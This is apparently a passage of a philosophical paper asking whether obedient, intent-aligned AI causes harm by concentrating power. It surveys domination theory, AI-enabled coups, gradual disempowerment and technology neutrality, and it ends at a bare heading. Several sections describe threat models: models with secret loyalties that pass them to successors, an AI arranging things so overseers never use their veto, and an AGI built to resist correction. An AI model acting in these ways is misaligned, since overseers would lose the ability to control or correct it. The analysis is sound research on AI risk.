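Sparrow and Luck mostly discuss an AI that decides for itself what to do about people, but an intent-aligned AI seems to have no will of its own to impose. Hamilton (2025) reports in *Digital Domination* that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue similarly that algorithms in government cannot dominate anyone because they have no wills.

This argument is too hasty when applied to current AI. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. An AI that can work through a long software task on its own seems to meet that standard. A better reason to think that an obedient AI imposes no will of its own is that it aims to carry out somebody else's.

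By Pettit's conditions, a very powerful AI would dominate even an operator it obeyed if it could stop obeying. A Roman emperor's guards had this kind of power over him. They served him, but they were also able to kill him, and sometimes they did. Even a loyal guard had power over the emperor unless something besides loyalty held the guard back. The AI's operator would be safe from domination if the AI were incapable of forming the aim of disobeying, or if the operator could reliably shut it down. Perfect intent alignment doesn't settle whether either is true, because it concerns the AI's present aims and not what could change them.

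For everyone else, the dominator is the operator. The government with the message reader can use it to interfere with its citizens at will. The AI's obedience makes this worse for the citizens, because a human clerk might refuse to open the letters, or tell a newspaper. Such refusals have always been a check on people in power, and losing them is part of how an operator could come to hold so much power. Sparrow's argument therefore still applies to an obedient AI, but with a human master. Sparks and Jayaram accept part of this. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, they want citizens to have equal influence over the bank's officials, so that the algorithm doesn't simply transmit its creators' will.

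Hamilton argues that companies already dominate people through advertising and social media algorithms. In one of his examples, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because ring advertisements might otherwise appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to avoid interference. This is a minor inconvenience, and by Pettit's standards it hardly touches a basic liberty. In Hamilton's more serious political example, executives of multinational platforms can influence elections in countries whose governments struggle to hold them to account. A company that can adjust how a popular AI answers political questions has the same kind of power.

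If everyone instead had an equally good, equally obedient AI, that could help a great deal. In the 1990s Pettit called the cure for domination "antipower", which Hamilton explains as the ability to exercise power in return over those who govern one's life. If my AI can block whatever yours attempts, you can no longer interfere with me at will.

However, it works only if defence is roughly as easy as attack. If any AI could do terrible damage before another could respond, people would be equally exposed, but Pettit wants security to be adequate as well as equal. The same software also gives more power to a company that can run a million copies than to a person who can run one. If everyone rents their AI from the same company, and the company can withdraw or retrain it, then they all depend on that company's goodwill. Pettit also relies on the law to protect people from each other. If every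 citizen could defy the police, they would have less to fear from the state, but they would also lose much of its protection.

### Do our fellow citizens dominate us?

If the mere capacity to interfere is enough for domination, other people may dominate us even without AI. Simpson argues that on Pettit's account nobody could ever be free. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can interfere alone, though any two could do it together. If one wants to interfere and the other two refuse, the slave is at the mercy of those two, since either could change his mind. Suppose instead that all three are benevolent. Two of them would have to change their minds before they could interfere, but the slave still depends on their goodwill and has reason to flatter them, so by the reasoning about the kind master he is still unfree.

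Anyone who lives among other people is in a similar position. Simpson describes a Dalit, a man from the bottom of India's caste system, drawing water from a well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, mobs killed Dalits for this. Suppose everyone in the village has since rejected caste, and the man draws his water without worry. Only the villagers' convictions now stop them from attacking him, and Pettit doesn't accept a master's good intentions as a safeguard.

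Pettit cannot easily say that unorganised groups have no power. He relies on citizens to use votes, protests and, as a last resort, revolution to resist a state that ignores them, and nobody can make a revolution alone. Simpson thinks this creates a dilemma. If citizens have this power together, they can also use it against any one of them. If they don't have it, the state dominates them all. Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's virtue.

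Pettit replies that an agent able to interfere with you is different from the possibility that such an agent might come to exist. A crowd of strangers who could attack you, but have no idea that they could act together, are not yet an agent with power over you. Hostile racists in a café do dominate you if each knows that the others would back him up in telling you to get out. Elections, courts and protests give citizens ready-made plans for jointly restraining a government, but not for persecuting an individual. Similarly, the rules of the road let drivers jointly avoid collisions but give them no way of jointly attacking cyclists.

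This seems a good answer for most of everyday life, but a weaker one for the village. The Dalit became free because the villagers' beliefs changed, so Simpson could say that Pettit is now letting good intentions make someone free, which he ruled out in the case of the kind master. The best response is probably that each villager faces an external check, because he would need others to join him in an attack and nobody would, while the kind master can act alone.

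If that is right, domination by a group depends on coordination, and an operator with thousands of obedient AI agents would have the power of a large group without having to persuade anyone to join. If Simpson is right instead that other people's inner restraint can be enough for freedom, a superintelligence with reliably good values need not make anyone unfree, and Sparrow's argument fails. But this defence would not apply to an obedient AI, which has only as much restraint as its operator wants it to have.

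### A gap that institutions may not close

Republicans usually deal with a dominating institution by reforming it. Rost (2026) asks in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* whether reform could work for a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. In his example, a constitution restricts the system's authority, and human institutions can override or dissolve the system and must periodically renew its mandate. He also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job, so the problems he finds would remain even if it were aligned.

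Rost tests this arrangement against six requirements and finds structural failures on four. He thinks better institutions might keep the system within its remit and prevent its breakdown from causing everything else to fail. He doesn't think they could prevent it from dominating citizens, or make its authority legitimate if citizens couldn't follow its reasoning.

Rost compares the system with a central bank. Central bankers are unelected experts, but legislators understand enough to judge their results and can change the bank's mandate, or tighten oversight and replace officials if the bank becomes too powerful. With a superintelligence, the domination comes from the gap in ability, and Rost thinks no such reform would remove that domination. An override would be a formality if the people entitled to use it couldn't make it work. He concludes that philosophers need a new theory of what it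 would mean to contest the decisions of something so much more capable than humans.

Rost's result may have been inevitable, because he takes his requirements from theories that assume people can roughly understand and challenge whoever governs them, and then applies them to a system people can't understand. He replies that the same requirements give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability. This shows that the requirements can distinguish between institutions, but not that they are the right ones for a superintelligence.

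Rost also moves too quickly from superior intelligence to the power to interfere. A system that could only read treaty reports and publish its findings might reason far better than its overseers and still have little direct power over them. It could mislead them, which Pettit would count as interference, but whether it could do much more would depend on what it had access to. Rost allows that the result might also change if several superintelligent systems checked each other. His conclusion is most convincing for a single system that has both a lasting advantage in ability and the means to act on it.

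People may also have a working override and never use it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) compares this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In the experiment, someone stands ready to make a man act in a certain way if he shows any sign of choosing differently. The man chooses to act that way on his own, so the other person never intervenes. Frankfurt thought the man was still responsible for what he did.

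Responsibility and freedom depend on different things, so this doesn't count against Pettit, even though the idle intervener is a lot like the kind master. The man is responsible because he acted for his own reasons, but he is still unfree in Pettit's sense because the intervener would not have let him do anything else.

Clark puts humans in the intervener's place, with an unused veto over an AI. For Clark, whether the veto is real depends on "whose work the idleness is". It is real if people leave the AI running for reasons of their own, but exists only in form if the AI has arranged things so that they never use it. Clark also notes that a veto humans can use at any time and for any reason is itself arbitrary power over the AI, so if domination can wrong an AI, the same principle would count against the veto.

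A perfectly intent-aligned AI would not steer its operator into inaction against the operator's wishes, but it would steer other people into inaction if the operator asked. A company could have its AI write the briefings that a regulator reads and draft flattering letters to the regulator's officials, until nobody there thought of shutting the system down. The regulator would still have a legal veto, but the company would have made sure that it went unused.

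## The view that obedient AI shifts power away from most people

Republican philosophers explain why it would be bad to live under someone's unchecked power, but they say less about how an obedient AI would bring this about. Other writers describe two ways it could happen. In one, AI gives its operators so much power that one of them eventually abuses it. In the other, governments and companies gradually stop serving most people once they no longer need those people, even if nobody abuses their power.

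### Friederich's argument about time

The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that AGI would be catastrophically dangerous even if it were intent-aligned in Christiano's sense. An AGI far more intelligent than any human would give great power to whoever ran it, and an aligned one would not resist what they did with it. The first operators might be decent people who used it to end poverty and prevent pandemics. But power could corrupt them, and others would eventually replace them. Friederich thinks an operator would almost surely misuse the AGI at some point, and that the result could be human extinction or permanent dystopia.

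Friederich describes three kinds of catastrophe. An operator could use the AGI as a weapon, perhaps by bypassing the people who now control nuclear weapons. A dictator could use it to find every opponent at home and defeat every rival abroad, and might even live much longer through AGI-assisted medicine, delaying the struggle over succession. Or a dictator could give the AGI so much authority that he couldn't take it back. This last case doesn't apply to a perfectly intent-aligned AGI, which would return the authority when he asked. He calls all three scenarios extremely speculative, and his argument doesn't depend on any one of them.

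He also borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between transition risks, which come from moving between two situations, and state risks, which last as long as a situation does. He classes misaligned AGI as mainly a transition risk, since the danger should fall to almost nothing once people know how to align AGI and have done so. Aligned AGI is mainly a state risk, because somebody could abuse it for as long as it exists. An argument about misuse can hardly come closer to the claim that an aligned AI is harmful simply by existing.

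The argument depends mostly on the words "in time". If the chance of catastrophic abuse is *p* every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such abuse in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of abuse | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |

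If the yearly chance of abuse were ten times lower, it would take about ten times as long to reach the same total risk. Friederich gives no yearly figure, but his conclusion that abuse is almost certain eventually requires only that the yearly chance never falls towards zero.

A constant yearly chance is a big assumption. If the chance starts at 1% a year but halves every 20 years as people learn to guard the AGI better, the total risk levels off at about 25%, however long the AGI exists. The yearly chance could also rise, for instance if each operator removed some of the checks on the next.

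The years are not independent either, because the same people and institutions would be in charge for many of them. If an arrangement is equally likely to be safe, with a 0.1% chance of abuse each year, or risky, with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one abuse over a century is about 36%. It would be about 42% if the years were independent, each with the average risk.

A long quiet period would be weak evidence of which arrangement people had. For example, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Even if the chance of such use had been 1% every year, there would have been a 44% chance of getting through those 81 years without it.

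Experts have estimated a related risk over a much shorter period. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's reasoning between rounds. On average, the experts who rated power centralisation gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before, and 11% if they made pragmatic efforts to reduce it. At constant odds, 18% over five years is about 4% a year. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and that is far less severe than a permanent dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues also point out that the figures summarise what experts believe, and that nobody has been able to calibrate them against real events.

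Friederich fears ordinary misuse, and each abuse, taken separately, is the fault of the operator and not the AGI. But his argument is about what happens when a capability outlasts every operator who has it, and choosing a good operator now does little to prevent later abuse.

### Symbiosis instead of obedience

Friederich considers several ways to keep aligned AGI while reducing the danger. Several operators could hold each other in check, as nuclear powers do. But deterrence works for nuclear weapons partly because everyone can tell when someone has used one, whereas an attack by AGI might be covert and easy to deny. A democracy could give only elected leaders access to AGI and set legal limits on how they used it. But if a leader ignored the limits, the AGI would behave like an army that puts the leader's wishes above the law, and other people might not be strong enough to stop it. Friederich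 also considers a ban, but thinks it would be hard to define, intrusive to enforce and useless against developers abroad.

Friederich proposes giving up on intent alignment. Liberal democracies would develop AGI as an "intergenerational social project", with goals of its own that made it resist capture by any individual. In this arrangement, which he calls symbiosis, people would broadly accommodate the AGI's goals, and it would support their welfare and respect their rights. He compares the arrangement to a constitutional court and to a university system whose norms of academic freedom help it resist politicians who want to use research for their own ends. The AGI might be publicly or privately owned, as power stations are.

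He also doubts that democracies should build aligned AGI first and convert it later. By then there might be many copies of it, and its operators would be very powerful and hard to persuade to give it up.

Symbiosis would let the AGI refuse a corrupt operator, but Sparrow's objection to a friendly master then applies again. An AGI that could resist every takeover might also resist a parliament trying to correct a mistake in its goals. A constitutional court is easier to accept because its judges retire and a large enough majority can amend the constitution. Friederich recognises part of this danger. If catastrophic misalignment is the greater risk, he says, it would be very dangerous for democracies to rush to build symbiotic AGI before dictatorships built their own. Soon after writing the article, he came to think that AGI development may have to slow down radically for things to go well.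 His argument against obedient AGI is stronger than his argument for trusting an AGI that can refuse.

### Coups without soldiers

Friederich says little about how an operator would take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a more detailed account in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing power has always needed help from many people, who could refuse. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might no longer need their help.

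Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make this more likely. The simplest is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A country might build military robots that follow the orders of its head of state, which would look normal because soldiers already do so. But soldiers also swear to uphold a constitution, and some would disobey an order to arrest the opposition, while a robot perfectly aligned with the head of state would carry it out.

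AI systems might also have secret loyalties. For example, an executive at an AI company could train a model that appears to serve the army that bought it but actually serves the executive. If the army is the model's operator, the model would be badly misaligned, even though it obeys the executive perfectly. Since AI now does much of the work of building new AI, the model could pass its loyalty on to its successors.

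Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems. With a model that nobody else had, the head of an AI company could plan a coup, find weaknesses in military computers and win over key politicians. This would be like having thousands of expert advisers with no risk that any of them would report the plot to the police.

How soon this could happen depends on how much coercive work governments hand over to machines, and human soldiers and police still do most of it. A coup leader also needs the country to keep running afterwards. In 1920, a group led by Wolfgang Kapp took over Berlin, but civil servants refused to cooperate, workers went on a general strike, and Kapp gave up after a few days. A coup leader whose AI could run the trains and the ministries would have less to fear from a strike.

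### When institutions stop needing people

Ordinary people always have some power because they can refuse to work, though they rarely use it as dramatically as in a general strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this power is one of the main reasons societies serve their members at all, and that AI could take it away without a coup.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures are reasonably good at giving people what they want. This is partly because people make deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function. A company has to offer wages that people will accept. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who can all cooperate less if it treats them badly enough. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has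 ever been without it.

If AI can do people's work better or more cheaply, institutions no longer depend on people to do it. Labour receives about 60% of GDP, according to Kulveit and colleagues. When earlier machines took over some kinds of work, people moved to others, but AI that could do nearly all cognitive work could take over the new jobs as well. People would then also lose influence as consumers, because without wages they would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what they want.

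Kulveit and colleagues compare states that rely on AI to rentier states, which get most of their income from something like oil instead of taxing their people. Such governments often have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. A state that lived on taxes from a few AI companies could be in the same position, and it might also have AI to do the work of its officials and police. Norway is an exception, since it became rich from oil and stayed democratic, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. This suggests that a country that is already well governed could keep its institutions through the change to AI.

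Culture is the hardest of the three to describe precisely. Stories and beliefs have always needed people to create them and pass them on, which made it somewhat harder for those that badly harmed these people to spread. AI could produce and spread culture without that limit. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI working alone. If the teams are more efficient but their work expresses human values less faithfully, more and more of the writing and art people encounter will come from such teams. This could happen even if the people in the teams are perfectly content with their assistants.

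Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in each area to make the others worse. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for looser rules, and a government that depends on their taxes has reason to agree. Looser rules then let companies replace workers faster. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a similar loop in which culture shapes people's politics, politics shapes how governments regulate the economy, and regulation affects how fast AI spreads and changes culture again. The paper says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections in this way, but the work it cites is from 2014, too early to show much about later elections.

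The loops matter because people normally use their influence in one part of society to fix problems in another. When an industry treats people badly, they vote for a government that will regulate it. If voters, workers and consumers all lose influence together, there may be nobody left with the power to put things right. The loss is a catastrophe only if it is also hard to undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By this definition, people could depend on AI without being permanently disempowered, just as they depend on the electricity grid but can still change who runs it and under what rules.

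Kulveit and colleagues worry that humanity as a whole will lose influence, but if every AI does what its operator wants, the operators still have influence. Competition could force them to delegate more than they would like, since a manager who insisted on checking every decision might lose out to one who didn't. Still, an owner who could have an AI company do anything at all would have power. Obedient AI is therefore more likely to shift influence from most people to a minority than to take it from everyone.

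### Why each firm might do it anyway

Companies might replace people with AI even if doing so is bad for everyone, as a made-up example shows. Two firms, A and B, each pay $10 million a year in wages and could replace their workers with AI that costs $2 million. Each sells $20 million of goods, half of it to the two firms' workers, who spend all their wages, split equally between A and B. Workers who lose their jobs find no others. The table gives the results in millions of dollars a year.

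| | B keeps its workers | B replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its workers | A's profit 10, B's profit 10, total wages 20 | A's profit 5, B's profit 13, total wages 10 |
| A replaces them | A's profit 13, B's profit 5, total wages 10 | A's profit 8, B's profit 8, total wages 0 |

In every box of the table, each firm's AI does exactly what the firm wants. If A replaces its workers, it saves $8 million. Those workers then spend $10 million less, but half of that loss falls on B, so A gains $3 million whatever B does. The same is true for B. If both firms replace their workers, both earn less than they did at the start, and the workers lose all their wages and can't afford the goods they used to buy.

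A single owner of both firms would bear the whole loss of spending, so they would keep the workers. With a hundred firms, each would bear only a hundredth of the loss it caused, so it would have a stronger incentive to lay workers off.

The example leaves out a lot. In most past cases of automation, many of the displaced workers found other jobs, and prices fell, which helped everyone who still had an income. The outcome could also be worse for the workers than in the example. If the firms found richer customers and made more money than before, the owners would have no reason to regret automating or to agree to stop.

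Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* to describe harms like this. Shah and colleagues later left structural risk out of their technical plan. In 2019, most people divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division drew too much attention to the last step before a harm, where somebody misuses a system or a system fails. Their main example is the First World War. Some historians think European railways helped bring the war about, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. The railways' interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

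They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Firm A couldn't prevent the harm by itself. If A is kind and keeps its workers while B replaces its own, A's profit drops to $5 million and half of the two firms' workers still lose their jobs. A law that applied to both firms could do more.

Most real cases have a mix of causes. Competitive pressure, for example, contributed to what looks like an accident in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that the car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off its emergency braking. The engineers were under pressure to impress a new chief executive and feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

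Competition between countries could have similar effects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would risk leaving one country behind, starting a war, and losing human control of the AI. Perfect alignment would remove only the last of these risks. A country might be quicker to attack in a crisis if it feared that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its nuclear submarines, and it would have more reason to fear an AI that obeyed the rival more reliably.

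### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment don't specify the social mechanisms involved. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that restrains it, and that they treat people almost as onlookers. In the past, people fought back when new machines threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in the European Union, China and the United States because their institutions differ so much, which makes a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely.

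He adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Expecting an outcome can also prevent it. If enough people come to believe that AI will make them powerless, they may organise in time to stop that from happening. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI.

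Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict and don't measure how strong the forces on each side would be. But some of the mechanisms can be spelled out, as the example of the two firms shows, and several of his examples support the view he is criticising. By his own account, the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. The writers could pressure the studios because the studios still needed their scripts. A strike by people whose work an AI could do equally well would achieve much less, so this kind of resistance is most likely to work early, while the workers are still needed. Jedlička also acknowledges that events might follow the gradual account for a long time before an upheaval interrupted them, that authorities might suppress the upheaval, and that his framework isn't a complete predictive model.

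The right to vote doesn't depend on being useful. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a corporate legal form for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could redistribute the profits from automation, especially to people who lose their jobs. Few pensioners, for example, have jobs and hardly any could serve in an army, but democratic governments rarely dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote.

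This is probably the best reply to Kulveit and colleagues, at least for democracies. Its weak point is that election results depend on people to enforce them. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because officials, judges and soldiers would refuse to help him stay. If obedient AI did their jobs, the result would depend on whether the AI's operator chose to respect it. A gradual loss of power could therefore make a sudden one easier, since each official or soldier a government replaced with AI would leave one fewer person who could refuse to take part in a coup. An aligned AI could also help citizens organise and watch their government, and it's unclear which effect would be larger.

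### American jobs and pay in late 2026

If AI were already making workers unnecessary on a large scale, the first signs should appear in jobs and pay. So far, the American figures are mixed.

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier (Carbonaro, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, 2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the government also lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs. Average hourly pay rose 3.0% over the year while inflation was near 4%, so a typical hour's pay bought slightly less than before.

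Some explanations for this don't involve AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. An economist Carbonaro quotes says an ageing workforce and lower immigration mean the country needs fewer new jobs to keep everyone employed. That makes the low unemployment rate less reassuring than it looks, because the rate can stay low while both jobs and workers become scarcer. It also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

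A count of the layoffs that companies attribute to AI would be a more direct measure, though not a very good one. A company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better than admitting to poor sales. The count would also miss companies that use AI instead of hiring new graduates, since they don't lay anyone off.

The share of national income that goes to employees is the measure that best fits the substitution argument. It should fall if AI is replacing workers, but it could also fall because a boom raises profits or because employers gain bargaining power. It also doesn't distinguish a chief executive's salary from a cleaner's.

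The argument is about influence, which neither jobs nor pay would measure. Where governments get their money would be a better guide. The US federal government still raises most of its revenue from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls, so it still has a strong financial reason to want Americans in well-paid work.

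## The view that societies, not machines, produce the harm

Suppose two countries get the same AI, which can do every office job. One country shares the proceeds among its people, while the other lets employers dismiss their clerks and leaves the clerks with nothing. The AI is the same in both, so a difference between the countries must explain why the clerks suffer in only one. This is the simplest reason to think that a capability harms nobody until a society puts it to use. If that is right, an obedient AI cannot be harmful simply by existing.

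### Pitt's argument that tools are neutral

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that technological objects contain no moral values. His 2014 paper takes its title from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Pitt defines a value as a person's endorsement of a state of affairs they prefer, which motivates them to act. Only people endorse things, so a gun has no values, although its maker and owner do.

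Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, reduces Pitt's main argument to two premises: if an object contained moral values, people could observe them, and people can't. Pitt says that when he looks at roads and bridges he sees bricks and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. He adds that the same object can serve different values for different people.

People can observe more about a language model than about a bridge. A model is a file of numbers, and nobody reading them would find greed or kindness, which seems to support Pitt. But a tester could give the model a thousand loan applications and find that it turns down people from one neighbourhood more often than equally creditworthy people from another. Pitt could reply that this is only a pattern of behaviour and that people do the valuing, but that pattern is what the applicants would object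 to.

Perfect intent alignment makes AI fit Pitt's thesis better. An AI with its own standards would add something to a job that didn't come from its operator, whereas a perfectly aligned AI aims only to do what its operator wants. That makes it about as close to a hammer as an intelligent system could be, so anyone who thinks hammers are neutral has good reason to think this AI is too, and to blame its operator for whatever harm it does. But its developer must still choose whom it obeys, and a developer who has it put a company's wishes ahead of its users' has already taken a side.

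Heyndels thinks Pitt goes wrong by treating tools as lumps of matter. A hammer can be a *bad* hammer, and physics has no term for that, so mass and shape are not enough to make something a hammer. Tools have functions, which people can discover by ordinary investigation, much as biologists discovered what hearts do. One of his examples is the city bench with spikes that stop homeless people from sleeping on it. Anyone can work out what the spikes are for, and their purpose includes a view about who belongs in that part of the city.

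A tool can also acquire a function that its inventor never intended. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not mean dynamite to kill people. But if factories kept making it partly because people used it to kill, Heyndels counts killing among its functions. By the same reasoning, surveillance could become a function of a translation AI if it stayed in production because governments bought it to spy on people.

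This is a good answer to the claim that objects can't have values, but an object can cause harm without having any. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock, has no values and still causes lung cancer. Pitt's argument shows at most that nobody should blame an obedient AI. People could still be worse off because it exists. The short essay *On Guns and other Devices* points out that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them, even if every shooting is entirely the shooter's fault.

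### How the bicycle got its shape

Pitt takes the gun or the bridge as given and asks whether it has values. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker think that social groups also settle what the object is. They set out this view, called the social construction of technology, in their 1984 paper *The social construction of facts and artefacts*.

Pinch and Bijker start from a rule in the sociology of science that true and false beliefs should be explained in the same way. They say a sociologist should not use one kind of explanation for X-rays and another for N-rays, a form of radiation that turned out not to exist. Applied to machines, the rule means that "it worked better" can't explain why a design succeeded, because people first had to agree on what counted as working.

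Their best-known example is the bicycle, whose standard model in the 1870s was the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing. The first step in the analysis is to identify the *relevant social groups*, each made up of people who see the object in the same way. For the Ordinary, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists groups including manufacturers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling.

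These groups understood the same bicycle differently, which Pinch and Bijker call *interpretive flexibility*. Young men enjoyed the Ordinary as a sport and a way of showing off, and its height was much of the appeal because riding it made them look brave. Others wanted a safe way to get to work and saw the height as a defect. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) describes the resulting conflict as one between speed and security.

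The argument ends in *closure*, when one design comes to seem obvious. John Dunlop, for example, offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration, which didn't bother sporting cyclists, and few people liked it at first because it was ugly and hard to engineer. Its speed then won over the people who had seen no use for it. *The Social Construction*, a set of university notes on the study, calls this closure by redefining the problem. Closure can also be rhetorical, when advertisers persuade people that a problem has gone away. After 1898, people took the diamond frame and air tyres for granted as parts of a bicycle.

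A chatbot in a school could go through the same stages. Pupils might see it as a tutor, teachers as a cheating machine, and the head teacher as a way to manage with fewer assistants. Its seller might announce that a new version prevents cheating, and the school might believe this without checking. Or the school might find that the chatbot is good at writing to parents and keep it for that, without anyone ever answering whether it harms learning. On Pinch and Bijker's view, it is too early to ask whether the chatbot is harmful by nature, because the school has not yet settled what it is.

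This flexibility has limits. Young men and their critics could disagree about what a penny-farthing was for, but anyone who fell off one could break an arm. Similarly, if an AI helps somebody make a nerve agent, the people who breathe it in will die however they interpret it.

### The dispute over Robert Moses's bridges

The low bridges on Long Island became the main test of whether an object can have a political effect of its own. In Winner's account, Robert Moses built about 200 overpasses so low that buses could not use his parkways. Some had nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses were twelve feet tall. White people with cars could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's public park, but poor and black New Yorkers usually relied on public transport. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*.

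Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, followed the story of Moses's low bridges from one author to the next and found that it changed. In one German version, Moses was an architect and his parkway was the only route to the beach. The more serious problem was that, as far as Joerges could tell, the story rested entirely on two conversations that Caro had decades later. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, said that Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, had noticed how low the bridges were, measured one with a yardstick and inferred the motive himself.

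Joerges also thinks the bridges weren't needed to keep buses out. Parkways began as long parks with a scenic drive through them, and American parkways excluded buses and lorries, apparently with a single exception. Engineers who wrote to Joerges told him that raising the bridges would have cost a great deal for no purpose. Long Island's railway and dense network of ordinary roads offered other ways to reach the beach. Jones Beach still stayed white, and Moses himself wrote in 1951 that an 80-cent one-way fare was keeping low-income families away.

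Joerges concludes that the power of a building or a bridge lies in its "authorization", meaning the accepted rules about who controls it and who may use it, and only rarely in its shape.

Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied in the same issue of the journal with *Do Artefacts Have Ambivalence?* They had found a timetable for buses to Jones Beach. Berry (2015) recalls on a historians' mailing list that they thought of publishing it alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". But they did not want to side with Joerges either, because doing so would imply that anyone could establish what Moses really intended. They called the story an urban legend that nobody could ever settle.

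Joerges (1999) answered in *Scams Cannot be Busted* that he had never set out to debunk Winner. He wanted teachers to use such well-made parables carefully, and he doubted that *any* technical object works the way Winner described.

None of this settles whether the story is true. A recent timetable shows little about the 1930s, and the historian Thomas Haigh, in the same discussion as Berry, suspected that buses had become lower over time. Other roads don't settle the question either, because a bad enough route can keep many people away. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* quotes Caro's account that bus passengers had to take local roads, which made the trip "discouragingly long and arduous".

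Woolgar and Cooper also gave up too early, because the height of a bridge can be measured even if Moses's intentions may be impossible to establish. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, measured bridge heights in 2017. He compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the same period, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017) reports Campanella's averages. The table adds Winner's twelve-foot bus for comparison.

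| | Height |
|---|---|
| Southern State Parkway (Moses), average clearance | 2.73 m |
| Hutchinson River Parkway, average clearance | 3.08 m |
| Saw Mill River Parkway, average clearance | 3.13 m |
| A twelve-foot bus | 3.66 m |

Campanella explains in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* that he had long doubted the story. After measuring the bridges, he concluded that Caro was probably right. He told Newsday, in *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*, that Moses was trying to copy the scenic parkways of Westchester County, north of the city, but built his bridges "substantially lower".

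This is good evidence against Joerges's claim that Moses did nothing unusual. All these parkways excluded buses, so the exclusion can't explain why Moses's bridges were 35 to 40 centimetres lower than the others. But the table is also a problem for Caro, because a twelve-foot bus would not have fitted under the average bridge on any of the three parkways, except perhaps in the middle of an arch. Moses could have blocked such buses by copying Westchester's heights. The measurements make it more likely that somebody chose to build low, but they don't show why.

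Shapiro's testimony is still the best evidence of the motive, because he worked for Moses. Campanella's evidence about Moses's character is mixed. Moses tried to discourage non-white people from using certain parks and pools, yet he gave Harlem a splendid pool, and 25,000 people came to its opening in 1936. Moses probably wanted the bridges low partly to keep buses out. The bridges are much less likely to have been the main reason so few black New Yorkers went to Jones Beach, given the fares, the lack of a railway line and the hostility they could expect there.

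### What survives if the story is wrong

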